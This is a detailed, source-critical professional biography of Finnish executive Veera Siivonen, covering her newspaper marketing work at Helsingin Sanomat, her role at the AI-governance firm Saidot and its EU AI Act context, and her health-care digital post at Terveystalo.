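# Veera Siivonen: a professional biography

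## Education and career in media and health care before 2023

Veera Siivonen (born 1980) is a Finnish business executive. From 2023 to 2025 she was Chief Commercial Officer, responsible for sales, marketing and bringing the product to market, at Saidot, a Helsinki company that sells software for AI governance. AI governance means the policies, processes and tools an organisation uses to choose artificial intelligence systems, assess their risks and assign responsibility for them. She entered the field after working for about nine years at the newspaper publisher Sanoma and for a time at Terveystalo, a large private health care company listed in Helsinki. She has since returned to Terveystalo, which announced her new role in *Veera Siivonen appointed Senior Vice President of Digital Care* (2025). She also sits on the board of Vincit, a listed Finnish software and consulting company. Vincit's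 web page *Board of Directors* now lists her as Veera Lainio, with the same birth year and career.

### Education

Siivonen holds an M.Sc. (Tech.), the Finnish master's degree in engineering, according to Terveystalo's *Veera Siivonen, CV*. Vincit gives the subject as industrial engineering. Neither company states the university or the year of the degree.

The Official Board's *Veera Siivonen*, an entry in a commercial directory of executives, lists the degree as completed at Aalto University in 2003. Aalto was formed in 2010, when three older institutions in the Helsinki area merged. The entry may refer to one of these, Helsinki University of Technology, since people often put the new name on an old degree. The year is harder to accept, because Siivonen turned 23 in 2003, which is young for a Finnish engineering master's. The directory also expands her title at Saidot, CCO, as "Chief Consumer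 Officer", which casts doubt on its other details. Both the year and the university remain unconfirmed.

### Sanoma and Helsingin Sanomat, 2011–2020

Neither company biography covers Siivonen's work before 2011, when she was about thirty. She was a project leader at Sanoma Digital from 2011 to 2013. In 2014 she moved to Sanoma's main newspaper, Helsingin Sanomat, as head of strategy and business development, and in 2017 she took over the paper's marketing. From 2019 to 2020 she was vice president for portfolio development and marketing at Sanoma News and Feature Media. These dates come from Terveystalo's biography, and Vincit's shorter summary of her Sanoma years is consistent with them.

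Vincit also credits her with "driving the digital transformation" of Helsingin Sanomat. That is a large claim, since the paper is Finland's national daily, with more than 380,000 subscribers in early 2018 in a country of 5.5 million, and its move to digital sales began long before she arrived. Sanoma's *Historic Turnaround for the Largest Nordic Daily Newspaper* (2018) dates the first digital subscriptions to 2003. WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, reported that the company decided to make a bundle of print and digital its main product after Apple launched the iPad in 2010, and added digital-only subscriptions in 2011. A paywall followed in 2012, and then a change from broadsheet to tabloid format, which *Helsingin Sanomat eases consumers, advertisers into paywall, format changes*, from the trade body International News Media Association (INMA), describes as a hard sell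 both to loyal readers and to people content with free news. Siivonen was at Sanoma Digital in those years, but it is unknown whether she was involved in any of these changes.

The paper repaired that paywall during her time there. It was a soft paywall that let visitors read five articles before they had to pay. Nieman Lab's *How Finland's Helsingin Sanomat has built digital success through "diamonds" in the rough* (2021) reports that by 2016 the editors had realised that people who reached the limit did not subscribe. INMA's *Helsingin Sanomat targets younger audience, digital subscriptions rebound* (2018) reports that digital subscriptions were selling mainly to older readers moving over from print, so the subscriber base had aged three years in two years. It also reports that younger people read the paper's articles online more than older people did, but got round the paywall with private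 browsing windows or links from social media, and thought it stupid to pay for something so easy to get free.

The paper responded by putting some articles behind a hard paywall, so that only subscribers could read them. It called these diamond articles. Kaius Niemi, the editor-in-chief, told Nieman Lab that the more usual padlock symbol did not convey the value of the journalism and could put off potential subscribers. The diamond articles were mostly long features on science, well-being, culture and society. Ordinary news stayed outside the paywall because the paper reasoned that nobody would pay for it when reliable news was free elsewhere. Staff first picked the diamond articles in their ordinary planning meetings, but subscriptions did not rise. Niemi then set up separate meetings to choose them, which changed the kind of story that went behind the paywall.

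Marketing had to make people want articles they could no longer read for free. The paper paid to promote diamond articles on social media, and a content marketing manager worked with the journalists on how each one looked there. The launch campaign featured reporters and the effort behind their stories. The paper also relaunched its brand. A survey had found that readers thought the initials HS more modern and more digital than the full name, so the advertising used HS for the first time. The agency TBWA made films that were aimed at young people in tone but would run in mass media, so the paper tested the concepts on every age group beforehand to make sure they would not drive away older subscribers.

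It is unclear how much of this was Siivonen's work. She may well have written the 2018 INMA article, since the file name of one of its illustrations begins with "Siivonen", but her authorship is unconfirmed. She and Vaalavuo wrote another article for the association, *Helsingin Sanomat campaign strengthens emotional connection to digital product*, which describes a campaign for the paper's updated app built on two video advertisements, one about war and one about inequality. The advertising trade site LBB covered the films in *Finnish Newpaper Helsingin Sanomat Releases New App* (2018). Nieman Lab's account, which is independent of the company, credits the diamonds to the editors and Niemi and does not mention her. The evidence suggests that she ran the marketing half of the change from 2017. She held the strategy post in 2016, when the paywall was under repair, and probably took some part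 in that work, but no source describes what she did.

The change worked. In August 2017 the paper had more than 200,000 digital subscribers, and Sanoma said that the diamond stories had accelerated the growth. By March 2018 it had more than 225,000. Digital-only subscriptions had risen 40% in a year, and the total number of subscribers had grown for the first time in 25 years. Total circulation grew by 2.4% in 2018, with print down 5.7% and digital up 11%, according to auditors' figures published by Sanoma. Digital-only subscriptions passed 100,000 in the autumn of 2019, out of about 260,000 digital subscriptions in total, according to Sanoma (2019). Growth continued after Siivonen left, and Nieman Lab counted more than 400,000 subscribers in 2021, which suggests that the growth did not depend on any one manager or campaign.

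### The "Land of Free Press" campaign, July 2018

While Siivonen was marketing director, a Helsingin Sanomat campaign drew attention far outside Finland. When Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Helsinki on 16 July 2018 for their first official summit, the newspaper and TBWA\Helsinki lined the road from the airport with the paper's headlines about the two presidents and the press, in English and Russian.

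The idea rested on the contrast in press freedom between Finland, then fourth in the World Press Freedom Index, and the United States and Russia, which stood 45th and 148th. The team went through thousands of old articles and reprinted what the paper had published about the two presidents, rather than writing new slogans against them, under the line "Mr. President, welcome to the land of free press." The headlines dated from 2000 to 2018, according to *Press freedom* (2018), an account by the International Press Institute, a network of editors on whose board Niemi sat. One bus-stop poster carried a February 2017 headline about Trump's anger over leaks and his complaint that the media were making it harder to meet Putin. Another, about Russia, read "The media went silent during the Putin era".

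The difficult part was placing the billboards because, for security reasons, nobody would disclose which way the presidents would drive. The team compared the possible routes, narrowed them to three, took every available billboard on all three and assigned 20 different designs to the sites by hand, according to the campaign's entry for the 2019 Cannes Lions advertising awards in Love the Work (2019), an online archive of such entries. The newspaper says in Love the Work (2019) that it had 18 days' notice of the summit and needed 16 of them to get from the idea to the finished posters. Love the Work's *The Land of Free Press* adds that the police took the keys to the advertising spaces two days before the summit and that some site owners hesitated to show the message. Counts of the billboards range from "280-plus" to a round 300.

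The Drum's *The Land of Free Press* (2018), a trade-press listing from the month of the summit, names Siivonen as marketing director among three people from the newspaper, alongside 18 from the agency and its production team. The One Show's *The Land of Free Press* (2019) lists her among 28 people as "Chief Marketing Officer", a more senior title than any in her CV. Neither list shows who had the idea for the campaign. Its public face was Niemi, whom the team chose as spokesman to give it a journalistic tone, according to the campaign's public relations entry in Love the Work (2019).

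The results come from the entrants, who wrote them to win prizes. They reported 2,600 news articles in 55 countries, a million interactions on social media, a 33% rise in the paper's brand image as measured by the polling company YouGov, and 19% year-on-year growth in new subscriptions in the month after the summit. The press coverage was plainly large; CNN ran a segment and The Economist wrote about the campaign. The entrants also reported a figure of 1.25 billion, which is much less reliable. In the Cannes entry, it is the number of "impressions", meaning occasions on which somebody could have seen the coverage, but in the newspaper's entry for Eurobest, a European advertising competition, it is the number of people reached.

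The 19% figure measures new subscriptions in a single month, not the size of the subscriber base. The entrants attribute it to the campaign because the paper did nothing else unusual at the time. But the paper had been growing for more than a year by then, and digital-only subscriptions were already up 40% in March. Some of the August subscribers would have come anyway, and the entries don't show how many. The claim that the campaign "ignited" a worldwide movement for press freedom is weaker still. Its main evidence is a wave of newspaper editorials that The Boston Globe organised that summer in response to Trump's attacks on the media.

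The campaign won the Grand Effie and a Gold at the Effie Awards Finland 2018, a contest for effective marketing, according to Effie's *Helsingin Sanomat & TBWA\ Helsinki's Press Freedom Campaign Wins Grand* (2019). Sanoma Media Finland, the paper's publisher, was the contest's long-standing media partner. In May 2019 the campaign won the top prize at INMA's Global Media Awards, which Indian Printer and Publisher's *Helsingin Sanomat wins top prize at INMA Global Media Awards* calls the global "Best in Show". Rick Edmonds, one of the judges, wrote in Poynter (2019), the journal of an American journalism institute, that nobody could claim the two presidents had "cleaned up their acts as a result", but that this had not been the point. He admired the campaign because it tied the defence of the press to a news event and avoided wordy statements of principle. According to Love the Work, it also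 won one Silver and two Bronze awards at Eurobest, earned points in two public relations categories of The One Show and was shortlisted at Cannes.

All of these prizes went to a team. The Grand Effie, for instance, is credited to the agency, the newspaper and the two billboard owners, JCDecaux and Clear Channel. Siivonen was the client's head of marketing. That role gave her a real share in the work, since a client has to approve and pay for a campaign that insults two visiting presidents, but it does not make her the campaign's author.

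### First period at Terveystalo

In 2020 Siivonen left publishing for Terveystalo, where she became senior vice president for marketing, brand and communications, a post similar to her last ones at Sanoma. She then moved from marketing to running the consumer business, which serves private individuals. Vincit describes her as a member of Terveystalo's management team throughout, responsible for both consumer business and marketing. Her work in both jobs is much less well documented than her newspaper years, and no campaign or set of figures stands out to judge her by.

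The sources also disagree about the dates. Terveystalo's CV lists her in the marketing post in 2020–2021 and in the consumer post in 2022–2023. Vincit gives 2022 as the end of her time in these posts. *Veera Siivonen*, an entry in the financial database Zonebourse, dates the change of post to January 2021 and her departure to November 2022.

The database is unreliable on its own. It appears to confuse one of her former employers with a Texas meat distributor called Sanoma Corp., and most of its Terveystalo dates fall on the first of January, which suggests they are defaults. November 2022 is at least a specific month, and it fits with Vincit. It also falls just after Terveystalo announced, in October 2022, a new organisation with three business areas from the following January (Terveystalo, 2023). A manager might well leave when her unit is about to change, though nothing connects her departure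 with the reorganisation. The two end dates may not conflict, because an executive can hand over her duties in November and remain an employee into the new year while her notice runs. Terveystalo, as the employer, should know when the employment ended, so 2023 is the better date for that. Late 2022 is at least as likely for the end of her work in the consumer post.

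## Saidot from 2023 to 2025: her arrival, the co-founder title and her work

### The company she joined

Siivonen joined Saidot in 2023, when it was five years old and still very small. Its chief executive, Meeri Haataja, started as a data scientist, worked as an AI consultant at Accenture and then led AI strategy at OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company, according to a biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. SoftwareReviews' *AI Registers* traces the idea for the company to Haataja's frustration at finding few meaningful ways to act on AI transparency. By March 2019 Saidot had a team of 12 and a platform on which organisations could document their AI systems and record who was accountable for them.

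Saidot then built the software behind the AI registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam. An AI register is a public list of the AI systems an organisation uses, what they are for and who is responsible for them. The two cities announced theirs on 28 September 2020. Wray (2020) reports in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* that they were thought to be the first in the world. Helsinki listed chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam listed a programme for monitoring parking and another that sorted problems reported by residents. Residents could also send feedback, according to Teivainen's *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch world's first open AI registers*. Both registers opened with only a limited selection of systems, according to TNW's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, so the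 cities may also have used systems that were not listed.

The company later offered the same idea to businesses, and Siivonen joined to sell it. MyHelsinki's *Saidot controls the risks of AI technology*, written while the EU was preparing its AI law, describes a product in beta that companies could use to keep a register of their AI applications, manage the risks and prepare for the new rules.

### The title of co-founder

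From autumn 2024, Saidot's announcements call Siivonen a co-founder, which would normally mean she helped start the company in 2018. The dated evidence is against that. In July 2018 she was marketing director of Helsingin Sanomat, and she stayed in publishing until 2020. Saidot's 2019 presentation names Haataja as co-founder and does not mention Siivonen. According to Amsterdam Smart City, Haataja also wrote the white paper on the two city registers, with Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio. MyHelsinki describes the founders as having long experience in AI development and data protection, which fits Haataja's career but not Siivonen's. Haataja's biographies at the Berkman Klein Center and in NordTalks' *Meeri Haataja* call her "co-founder", so she presumably started the company with somebody, but neither says with whom.

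Siivonen had a different title when she first appeared in news about the company in October 2023. EU-Startups and Tech.eu's *Finnish AI governance startup Saidot secures €1.75M for safe AI implementation* both called her Chief Commercial Officer and Partner, and called Haataja the founder. Her speaker biography for SXSW, the technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas, still listed her as "Partner" in March 2024. A partner often owns part of a business, but whether Siivonen held shares in Saidot is unconfirmed.

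The earliest dated text that calls her a co-founder is TNW's *6-fingered gloves sent to Sam Altman and EU leaders* (2024), from 2 October 2024, so her title changed at some point in the preceding seven months. Saidot used the new title in its press releases that autumn and in a partnership announcement in March 2025. The CV that Terveystalo published in December 2025 lists her as "Co-founder and CCO" for 2023–2025, so even her own summary of her career does not place her at the company when it began. Nordic Startup News' *The Slush Chronicles*, an interview from the 2024 edition of Slush, the annual start-up conference in Helsinki, reports that it was her second Slush as an entrepreneur. That would make 2023 her first, which is consistent with the CV.

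Siivonen joined Saidot in 2023 and took the co-founder title about a year later. Saidot is not known to have explained the title publicly. Accounts of the company's founding still credit Haataja, whom AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) calls "Founder and CEO".

Siivonen also chaired Saidot's board, a position her CV leaves out. She signed Saidot's *Tilinpäätös 1.1* (2024), the company's registered accounts for 2023, as chair in June 2024, and signed its *Tilinpäätös 1.1* (2025) as chair a year later. The other members were Haataja, Steliana Stoyanova and Mårten Teir. In a Finnish company the board appoints and supervises the chief executive, so Siivonen ran sales under Haataja and also chaired the board Haataja answered to. That gave her more authority than a hired head of sales would usually have. Her role as chair is better documented than the co-founder title because it appears in signed accounts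 that the company had to file.

### The seed round and the accounts

Besides running sales and marketing, Siivonen helped customers with their use of AI, according to her SXSW biography. Speakers supply these biographies themselves, and her published CV only partly supports the claim in hers that she has more than 20 years of experience in digital technology and business strategy.

Siivonen's first recorded appearance for Saidot was in October 2023, when the company announced a seed round, an early sale of shares to outside investors, totalling €1.75 million. Crowberry Capital, a venture capital firm based in Iceland and Denmark, and the Finnish firm Ventic together invested €1.5 million, and the state agency Business Finland added €250,000 from a programme for young companies. Saidot planned to spend the money on selling its software in Europe and on new tools for customers who used generative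 AI. Its customers already included the Scottish Government and Deloitte. Siivonen told EU-Startups that the company had built a strong connection with the investors during the discussions, which suggests that she took part in them, though nothing shows how large her part was.

The accounts for 2023 record €1.6 million of new equity, which is €100,000 more than the investors are said to have paid. A capital loan of exactly €100,000 left the balance sheet in the same year, so the lender probably took shares instead of repayment.

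The accounts also give the only hard figures by which to judge the commercial side of the company in her time.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €461,476 | €254,279 | €338,473 |
| Grants | €83,621 | €227,357 | €297,300 |
| Loss for the year | €14,561 | €260,451 | €988,402 |
| Cash at year end | €301,925 | €1,345,532 | €336,064 |

Saidot's revenue grew by a third in 2024, Siivonen's first full year there, but was still well below its level in 2022, before she joined. The comparison with 2022 may be unfair to her, because some of the earlier revenue may have come from projects done with subcontractors, which the company gave up as it turned to selling software. Saidot spent about €157,000 on outside services in 2022 and only €26,000 in 2023, but the accounts do not break revenue down, so this explanation is a guess.

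In 2024, the average number of staff doubled from six to 12, and the company used up about €1 million of its cash while sales rose by €84,000. Grants brought in almost as much as customers did. Investors expect a start-up to lose money after a seed round, and two of the best-known projects of her time there, the glove campaign and the Microsoft integration, came too late in the year to affect its sales much. Still, Saidot was a very small business at the end of 2024, although its publicity could easily give a different impression.

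### The six-fingered gloves

The campaign "What's Your 6th Finger?" began in autumn 2024. Image generators at the time were notorious for drawing people with too many fingers, and Saidot had six-fingered gloves made and sent them to well-known people. The extra finger stood for AI risks that are easy to miss. The company named three of these: biased results (for example in recruitment), copyright infringement, and false information that a model makes up.

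In its press release, Saidot gave each of the main recipients a compliment and a request. It praised Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for holding back the video generator Sora until it was safer, and asked him to align AI with human values. It credited Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, with the EU AI Act and asked her to implement it in a way that left room for innovation. Mark Zuckerberg's gloves were about where Meta got its training data. Scarlett Johansson's were about everyone's right to their own voice, after OpenAI had used a voice very like hers. (The release dates that dispute to 2023, but it broke out in May 2024, as TNW reports.) Other pairs went to the British Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, the heads of Hugging Face and Klarna, the incoming EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani.

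Siivonen was the press contact, and she and Haataja were the two people quoted. She said the gloves made the risks "more tangible and understandable for all". The release does not identify who had the idea. Like the "Land of Free Press" billboards, the campaign addressed powerful people by name and used a physical object to get into the news. Siivonen was in charge of marketing at Saidot, so she must at least have approved it.

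It worked as publicity, at least in the technology press. TNW covered it with some mockery, comparing the gloves to serial killers' calling cards and remarking that Saidot "naturally" also recommended its own platform. No recipient is known to have replied. The metaphor is imperfect, because a sixth finger is easy to see at a glance, whereas bias in a recruitment system is hard to detect from a single result.

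### Microsoft and Miltton

In November 2024 Saidot announced an integration with Microsoft Azure AI, the part of Microsoft's cloud service on which companies build and run AI models. A company that uses Azure keeps its models in a registry, which is mainly a tool for data scientists. The integration let the company import its list of models into Saidot's platform, where it could name an owner for each model, write guidelines for its use, and link it to known risks, datasets and the systems that depend on it. The platform could then alert the people responsible when any of these changed. Haataja said the purpose was to connect the daily work of data scientists with that of risk and compliance staff. The integration was due to open to customers in December 2024.

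Siivonen was again the press contact, and said Microsoft's reach would let Saidot serve "countless organisations". Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of product for responsible AI, contributed a friendly statement, which was valuable to a company with 12 employees. The announcement describes a technical connection and a collaboration, but mentions no investment by Microsoft and no promise to sell Saidot's product. That is more modest than the major partnership Nordic Startup News reported.

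The partnership with Miltton, a Finnish consultancy for sustainability, change management and communications, followed on 27 March 2025. The two partners planned to offer Miltton's advice together with Saidot's software to companies that had to bring their use of AI under control. Miltton (2025) did not give financial terms or name a first customer. It quoted, among others, Kaius Niemi, deputy chief executive of Miltton Group and former editor-in-chief of Helsingin Sanomat. It is unknown whether his acquaintance with Siivonen led to the deal.

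In the announcement, Siivonen argued that management's commitment to AI governance was important for business benefits as well as for compliance. She cited a McKinsey survey in which chief executives' oversight of AI governance was among the factors most closely correlated with higher profits from generative AI. The survey only weakly supports her claim, because the companies reported the profits themselves and a correlation cannot show that governance produced them. A chief executive who takes AI seriously may well do many other things that raise profits.

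### Her views on the EU AI Act

Her fullest public statement on regulation is the Slush interview of November 2024. She discussed the EU AI Act, which had entered into force that August and sets duties for AI according to its use and risk. Siivonen expected small companies to struggle with the cost of compliance, and said that failing to comply could also damage their reputation. She was not sure that all EU countries would apply the rules in the same way, and saw this as a possible weakness of the law. She did not regard the rules as a major threat to Europe's ability to compete with the United States and China. She considered Europe's lack of resources for developing top models a separate problem that could hold back both the use of AI and innovation.

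EU lawmakers later accepted some of her points. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for supervision were late. It relaxes a duty to train staff in AI, partly because that duty weighed on smaller firms, and extends some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It supports her less strongly on uneven enforcement, since it tells the authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" but does not find that either had happened.

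She also said that the Act "focuses only on regulating high-risk AI, not all AI applications". High-risk AI means, roughly, systems used for sensitive decisions such as hiring, and systems that serve as safety parts in regulated products. She was right that the Act does not regulate every application, since many everyday uses of AI carry few duties or none, but wrong that it regulates only high-risk AI. The Act bans some practices outright, and it requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark synthetic images, sound and text. It also covers companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Siivonen knew this, because earlier in the same interview she had mentioned the rules for foundation models, an older name for much the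 same thing. She was probably simplifying to reassure people who feared that the law would reach every use of AI.

Her remark fits the law even less well in December 2026, because the high-risk rules are the main part that does not yet apply.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans; support for staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
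| Transparency duties, such as disclosing chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (postponed from August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (postponed from August 2027) |

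General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Public authorities have until August 2030 for the high-risk systems they already use. The amendment rolled back almost nothing already in force, though *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to it, states that it rolled back nothing. The exception is the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. Companies previously had to ensure this training, but now need only support it.

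Saidot sold software that helps companies comply, so Siivonen had a commercial interest in a demanding law and in companies worrying about the cost of breaking it. This interest shows most clearly in her answer to a question about how the Act would adapt to changes in AI. She talked about improving tools and the collaboration with Microsoft, but not about the Act. Her interest does not make her wrong about the costs for small firms, and lawmakers ended up agreeing with her on that point. But it gave her good reason to present compliance as difficult and Saidot's product as the remedy. The 2026 postponement removed the nearest deadline that a company like Saidot could point to.

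### Talks, articles and awards

Siivonen's only documented conference session in these years was an hour-long one at SXSW on 11 March 2024, hosted by Future Media Hubs, a network of media companies. Peter Green of Nordic Startup News heard Saidot's talk on AI governance at the festival and arranged the Slush interview as a result. The site also published an audio version of the interview, which was generated by Google's NotebookLM and is not a recording of her.

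Siivonen mostly spoke for Saidot in short statements to the press, as one would expect of a commercial director. No article or podcast of her own on AI governance has turned up, and her known articles are all about newspaper marketing. Her colleagues discussed AI governance at length on podcasts. Haataja spoke about the risks of generative AI on a programme by Sama (2024), a company that supplies training data. Iiris Lahti, Saidot's head of services and customer success, appeared on Pihlaja's podcast, in *AI Governance in Practice*. Siivonen has no known personal awards from her time at Saidot or before.

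## Return to Terveystalo and the Vincit board, 2025 to 2026

### The Digital Care appointment

On 19 December 2025 Terveystalo announced to the Helsinki stock exchange that it had appointed Siivonen to its executive team as Senior Vice President of Digital Care, a new unit. She would report to the chief executive, Ville Iho. She was returning to a company where she had run marketing and then the consumer business. The announcement gave no starting date, but according to Terveystalo's *Corporate Governance Statement 2025* she joined the executive team in January 2026, though the exact day is unconfirmed.

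In Terveystalo's announcement, Iho explained the appointment by saying he expected the company's own digital platform to create a growing share of its value, by making the company more efficient and giving customers more. He called the new unit critical. Siivonen said she was glad to be working with Terveystalo's staff again and excited about the job, but did not say why she had taken it. She believed AI and other digital tools would open up new ways to improve health care and make it more efficient while taking account of the field's particular features. Both statements are typical of such announcements, and neither includes a goal by which anyone could later judge her work.

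Terveystalo's revenue fell by about 5% in 2025, to €1,279 million, while its adjusted operating profit rose from €140.5 million to €156.3 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Demand was weak because employers were spending less on occupational health, fewer people than usual had respiratory infections and the public sector was buying less. The number of salaried employees fell from 9,153 to 8,356 in the same year. The company wants digital systems to raise productivity by up to ten times, but doesn't define productivity or give a deadline. It expects substantial savings from AI health assistants and from automating routine work in its chat and remote services. Siivonen now runs many of those services, so she is probably responsible for much of the target.

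### What the unit does

Digital Care runs Terveystalo's digital doctor and nurse services, digital occupational health, customer steering, the customer service centre and "AI Care solutions", a term the company did not explain. Finnish employers buy occupational health care for their staff, and Terveystalo provides it to about 722,000 people through more than 25,000 companies.

Customer steering means guiding patients to the right service and treatment. Someone with a sore back, for instance, may book a doctor when a physiotherapist would do, or travel to a clinic about something a nurse could settle in a chat. Good steering gets patients to the right person sooner, saves doctors' time and, where an employer pays, keeps the bill down. These aims usually agree, but they can conflict when the best service for the patient costs more. Siivonen's unit handles the steering as well as the chats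 and the telephone service, so it is many patients' first contact with Terveystalo.

The size of the unit is unknown. Terveystalo reports results for health care services in Finland, a group of smaller businesses such as dental care and staffing, and Sweden, but not separately for Digital Care. Company-wide figures give only an upper limit. Terveystalo's app has about 2.7 million registered users, and the company counted 7.2 million customer visits in Finland in 2025. Its annual report gives 2.1 million individual customers for that year, while a stock exchange release from August gives 1.2 million (Terveystalo, 2026), so at least 600,000 registered users were not customers in 2025.

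Siivonen runs only part of Terveystalo's digital work. Ilari Richardt has led a separate unit, Digital Services, since March 2023. He is a former software developer who rose through the company's digital development, and he speaks for the company on how it builds its software. His unit probably develops the systems and hers uses them to provide care, though her unit also includes AI Care solutions, which makes the division less clear.

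In June 2026 Terveystalo adopted a new strategy called ARC, which stands for "AI and data-powered, Reach through growth and access and Customer-centricity". The strategy makes Siivonen's field more important to the company, but Sanna Ahonen is responsible for carrying it out. Ahonen, who came from the industrial company Hiab, took up the new post of Chief Transformation Officer on 10 August and leads the work together with the business areas. Siivonen's results in 2026 are not public.

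### Her statements on AI in health care

Her fullest remarks on AI since her return are in Terveystalo's *This is how technology is revolutionizing healthcare*, an article from the first half of 2026 in which she and Richardt present the company's occupational health services. The article is promotional and mixes services already in use with things the company hopes to do.

Siivonen said that AI makes it possible to notice earlier that an employee needs care, and to guide that person more smoothly to the right place. Patients would no longer have to know which service they needed, because digital tools would help them find it, which amounts to a more automated form of customer steering. Part of this already exists in a digital occupational health platform that Terveystalo had recently launched, though Siivonen did not build it. The platform uses data from across a client's organisation to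 help identify teams and employees at risk of burnout or of losing their ability to work. It appears to be the one that Terveystalo was developing through a joint venture set up in 2025 with the Swedish technology company MedHelp, to replace its older occupational health systems during 2026. The article doesn't give figures on how often the platform identifies the right people, or explain how much of the information about individual employees their employer can see, which matters a great deal when the information concerns burnout.

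She gave obesity treatment as an example of a smoother path through care, in which the first appointment may take place at a clinic and the rest of the treatment continues digitally. It is unclear whether this service was already available to patients or whether she expected it to be.

Her second claim was that doctors have more time for the patient and spend less time looking at a screen when AI quickly gathers the essential patient data or helps with the notes. Both tools are in use. The summaries are part of Ella, Terveystalo's new patient record system, which shows the most important information about a patient in a single view. Terveystalo launched Ella in February 2026, within a month or two of Siivonen's arrival, and was still extending it to more users in stages. She deserves no credit for the system itself, because the company had been developing it with its doctors and other staff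 since before she returned.

The help with notes also began before her appointment. In Terveystalo's *Here are the digital trends in healthcare 2025* (2025), Richardt described it as commonplace in the company's chat service. Working with Gosta Labs, Terveystalo then tested it with a small group of doctors at its clinics and planned to offer it to its professionals in early 2026. In the company's own follow-up, 55% of the AI's suggestions went into the record unchanged, 43% needed changes and 2% were rejected. Terveystalo presented this as evidence of high quality and reported that professionals had more time for patients. But staff still had to read every suggestion, and they corrected or rejected nearly half. The time saved depends on how long those corrections took, so the percentages alone cannot confirm Siivonen's claim.

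She said it was particularly exciting that AI could open up health data to patients as well as professionals, for example in a chat that "could present a patient's medical history to the patient" in an understandable way. This was still a plan, and Terveystalo is not known to have launched such a chat. Its public AI assistant is a much simpler tool that finds general information and cannot pass a conversation on to customer service. Terveystalo's *Smooth assistance for your needs* tells people never to share personal or health information with AI bots.

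A chat for patients about their medical histories would also be riskier than the tools for doctors. Doctors have the training to notice an error in a summary, and the Gosta Labs figures show that professionals do make corrections, but patients would often have no way to tell. In Saidot's glove campaign, Siivonen had helped to publicise the risk of models making up false information, but she did not raise it in the article.

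She did address one risk, the use of patients' data. She said that Terveystalo builds such services securely, so that the data does not become training material for "global AI models". A model learns from the data it is trained on, and people reasonably worry that a model trained on patient records could later reveal parts of them. Under her promise, Terveystalo could still send patient data to an outside company's model for processing, as long as nobody trains the model on it, and could still train models of its own.

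Richardt went further and argued that Terveystalo ensures data security and compliance with Finnish law by developing its software itself. That argument is weaker for the occupational health platform and the note-taking tool, since MedHelp and Gosta Labs contributed to them. Terveystalo needs agreements with such partners on how they may use the data, and it needs to check that they comply. This is ordinary AI governance of the kind Siivonen used to sell, but her role in it at Terveystalo is unknown.

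### The Vincit board

Vincit's shareholders first elected Siivonen to the board at the annual general meeting on 26 March 2025, while she was still at Saidot. She was one of three new members on a board of five. She has never had an operational job at Vincit, though one business directory records only that she "joined Vincit", which sounds like a change of employer.

Each board member other than the chair receives €24,000 a year, half of it in Vincit shares, and €500 for each committee meeting, according to Vincit (2025). Siivonen has sat on the personnel committee since the board created it on the day of her election. The three-member committee prepares the appointment and pay of the chief executive and other senior managers, looks for their successors, and assesses the company's bonus and share schemes. She did nothing like this in her earlier posts, which were mostly in marketing and sales.

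The shareholders re-elected her on 25 March 2026, and the board put her back on the personnel committee. The fees stayed the same. Vincit (2026) also reported that the company would pay no dividend for 2025, her first year on the board, after paying €0.11 a share for 2024. By then Vincit had added AI to the standard business description at the end of its releases. Her years at Saidot are an obvious qualification for such a company's board, but Vincit gave no reason for choosing her in either release.

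Vincit's board considers Siivonen independent of the company and its major shareholders. It assesses this every year, although Vincit does not follow the Finnish corporate governance code for listed companies. During her first period at Terveystalo, she overlapped with Ilkka Laurila, who worked there from 2012 to 2022, for part of that time as chief financial officer, and joined Vincit's board in 2026. The pension insurers Varma and Ilmarinen are also large shareholders in both companies, which is common in Finland. Neither fact ties her to Vincit's management or makes her a representative of its owners, so the assessment looks sound.

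### Present positions and name

In December 2026, Siivonen is Senior Vice President of Digital Care at Terveystalo and a member of Vincit's board. The most recent source for both roles is Vincit's board page as of 2 December 2026, which lists the Terveystalo post as her main occupation.

The evidence for her place on Terveystalo's executive team is slightly older, and the team changed several times during the year. Terveystalo's *CEO and Executive Team* listed her in June 2026, after two managers from the Finnish health care business had joined in April. One of them, Tiina Tissari, is in charge of consumer and insurance customers, which covers much of the work Siivonen did in 2022. At the end of June, Terveystalo (2026) announced that Henri Mäenalanen, head of the smaller businesses, would leave. Ahonen joined in August, and a new head of human resources, Hilppa Rautpalo, was due to start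 by the middle of that month. None of these changes concerned Digital Care. Siivonen still held her post in December, and it came with a seat on the team, so she is almost certainly still a member.

Vincit's page lists her as Veera Lainio. The biography there matches Siivonen's. Vincit lists Lainio on the personnel committee with Matti Copeland and Kaarina Ståhlberg, and its March 2026 release listed Siivonen with the same two members. Terveystalo still called her Siivonen in June 2026.

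Terveystalo lists the Vincit seat as her only main position of trust, and Vincit lists no others. This is weak evidence that she no longer chairs Saidot's board, because her CV had already left that role out. Whether she still has any tie to Saidot is unconfirmed.
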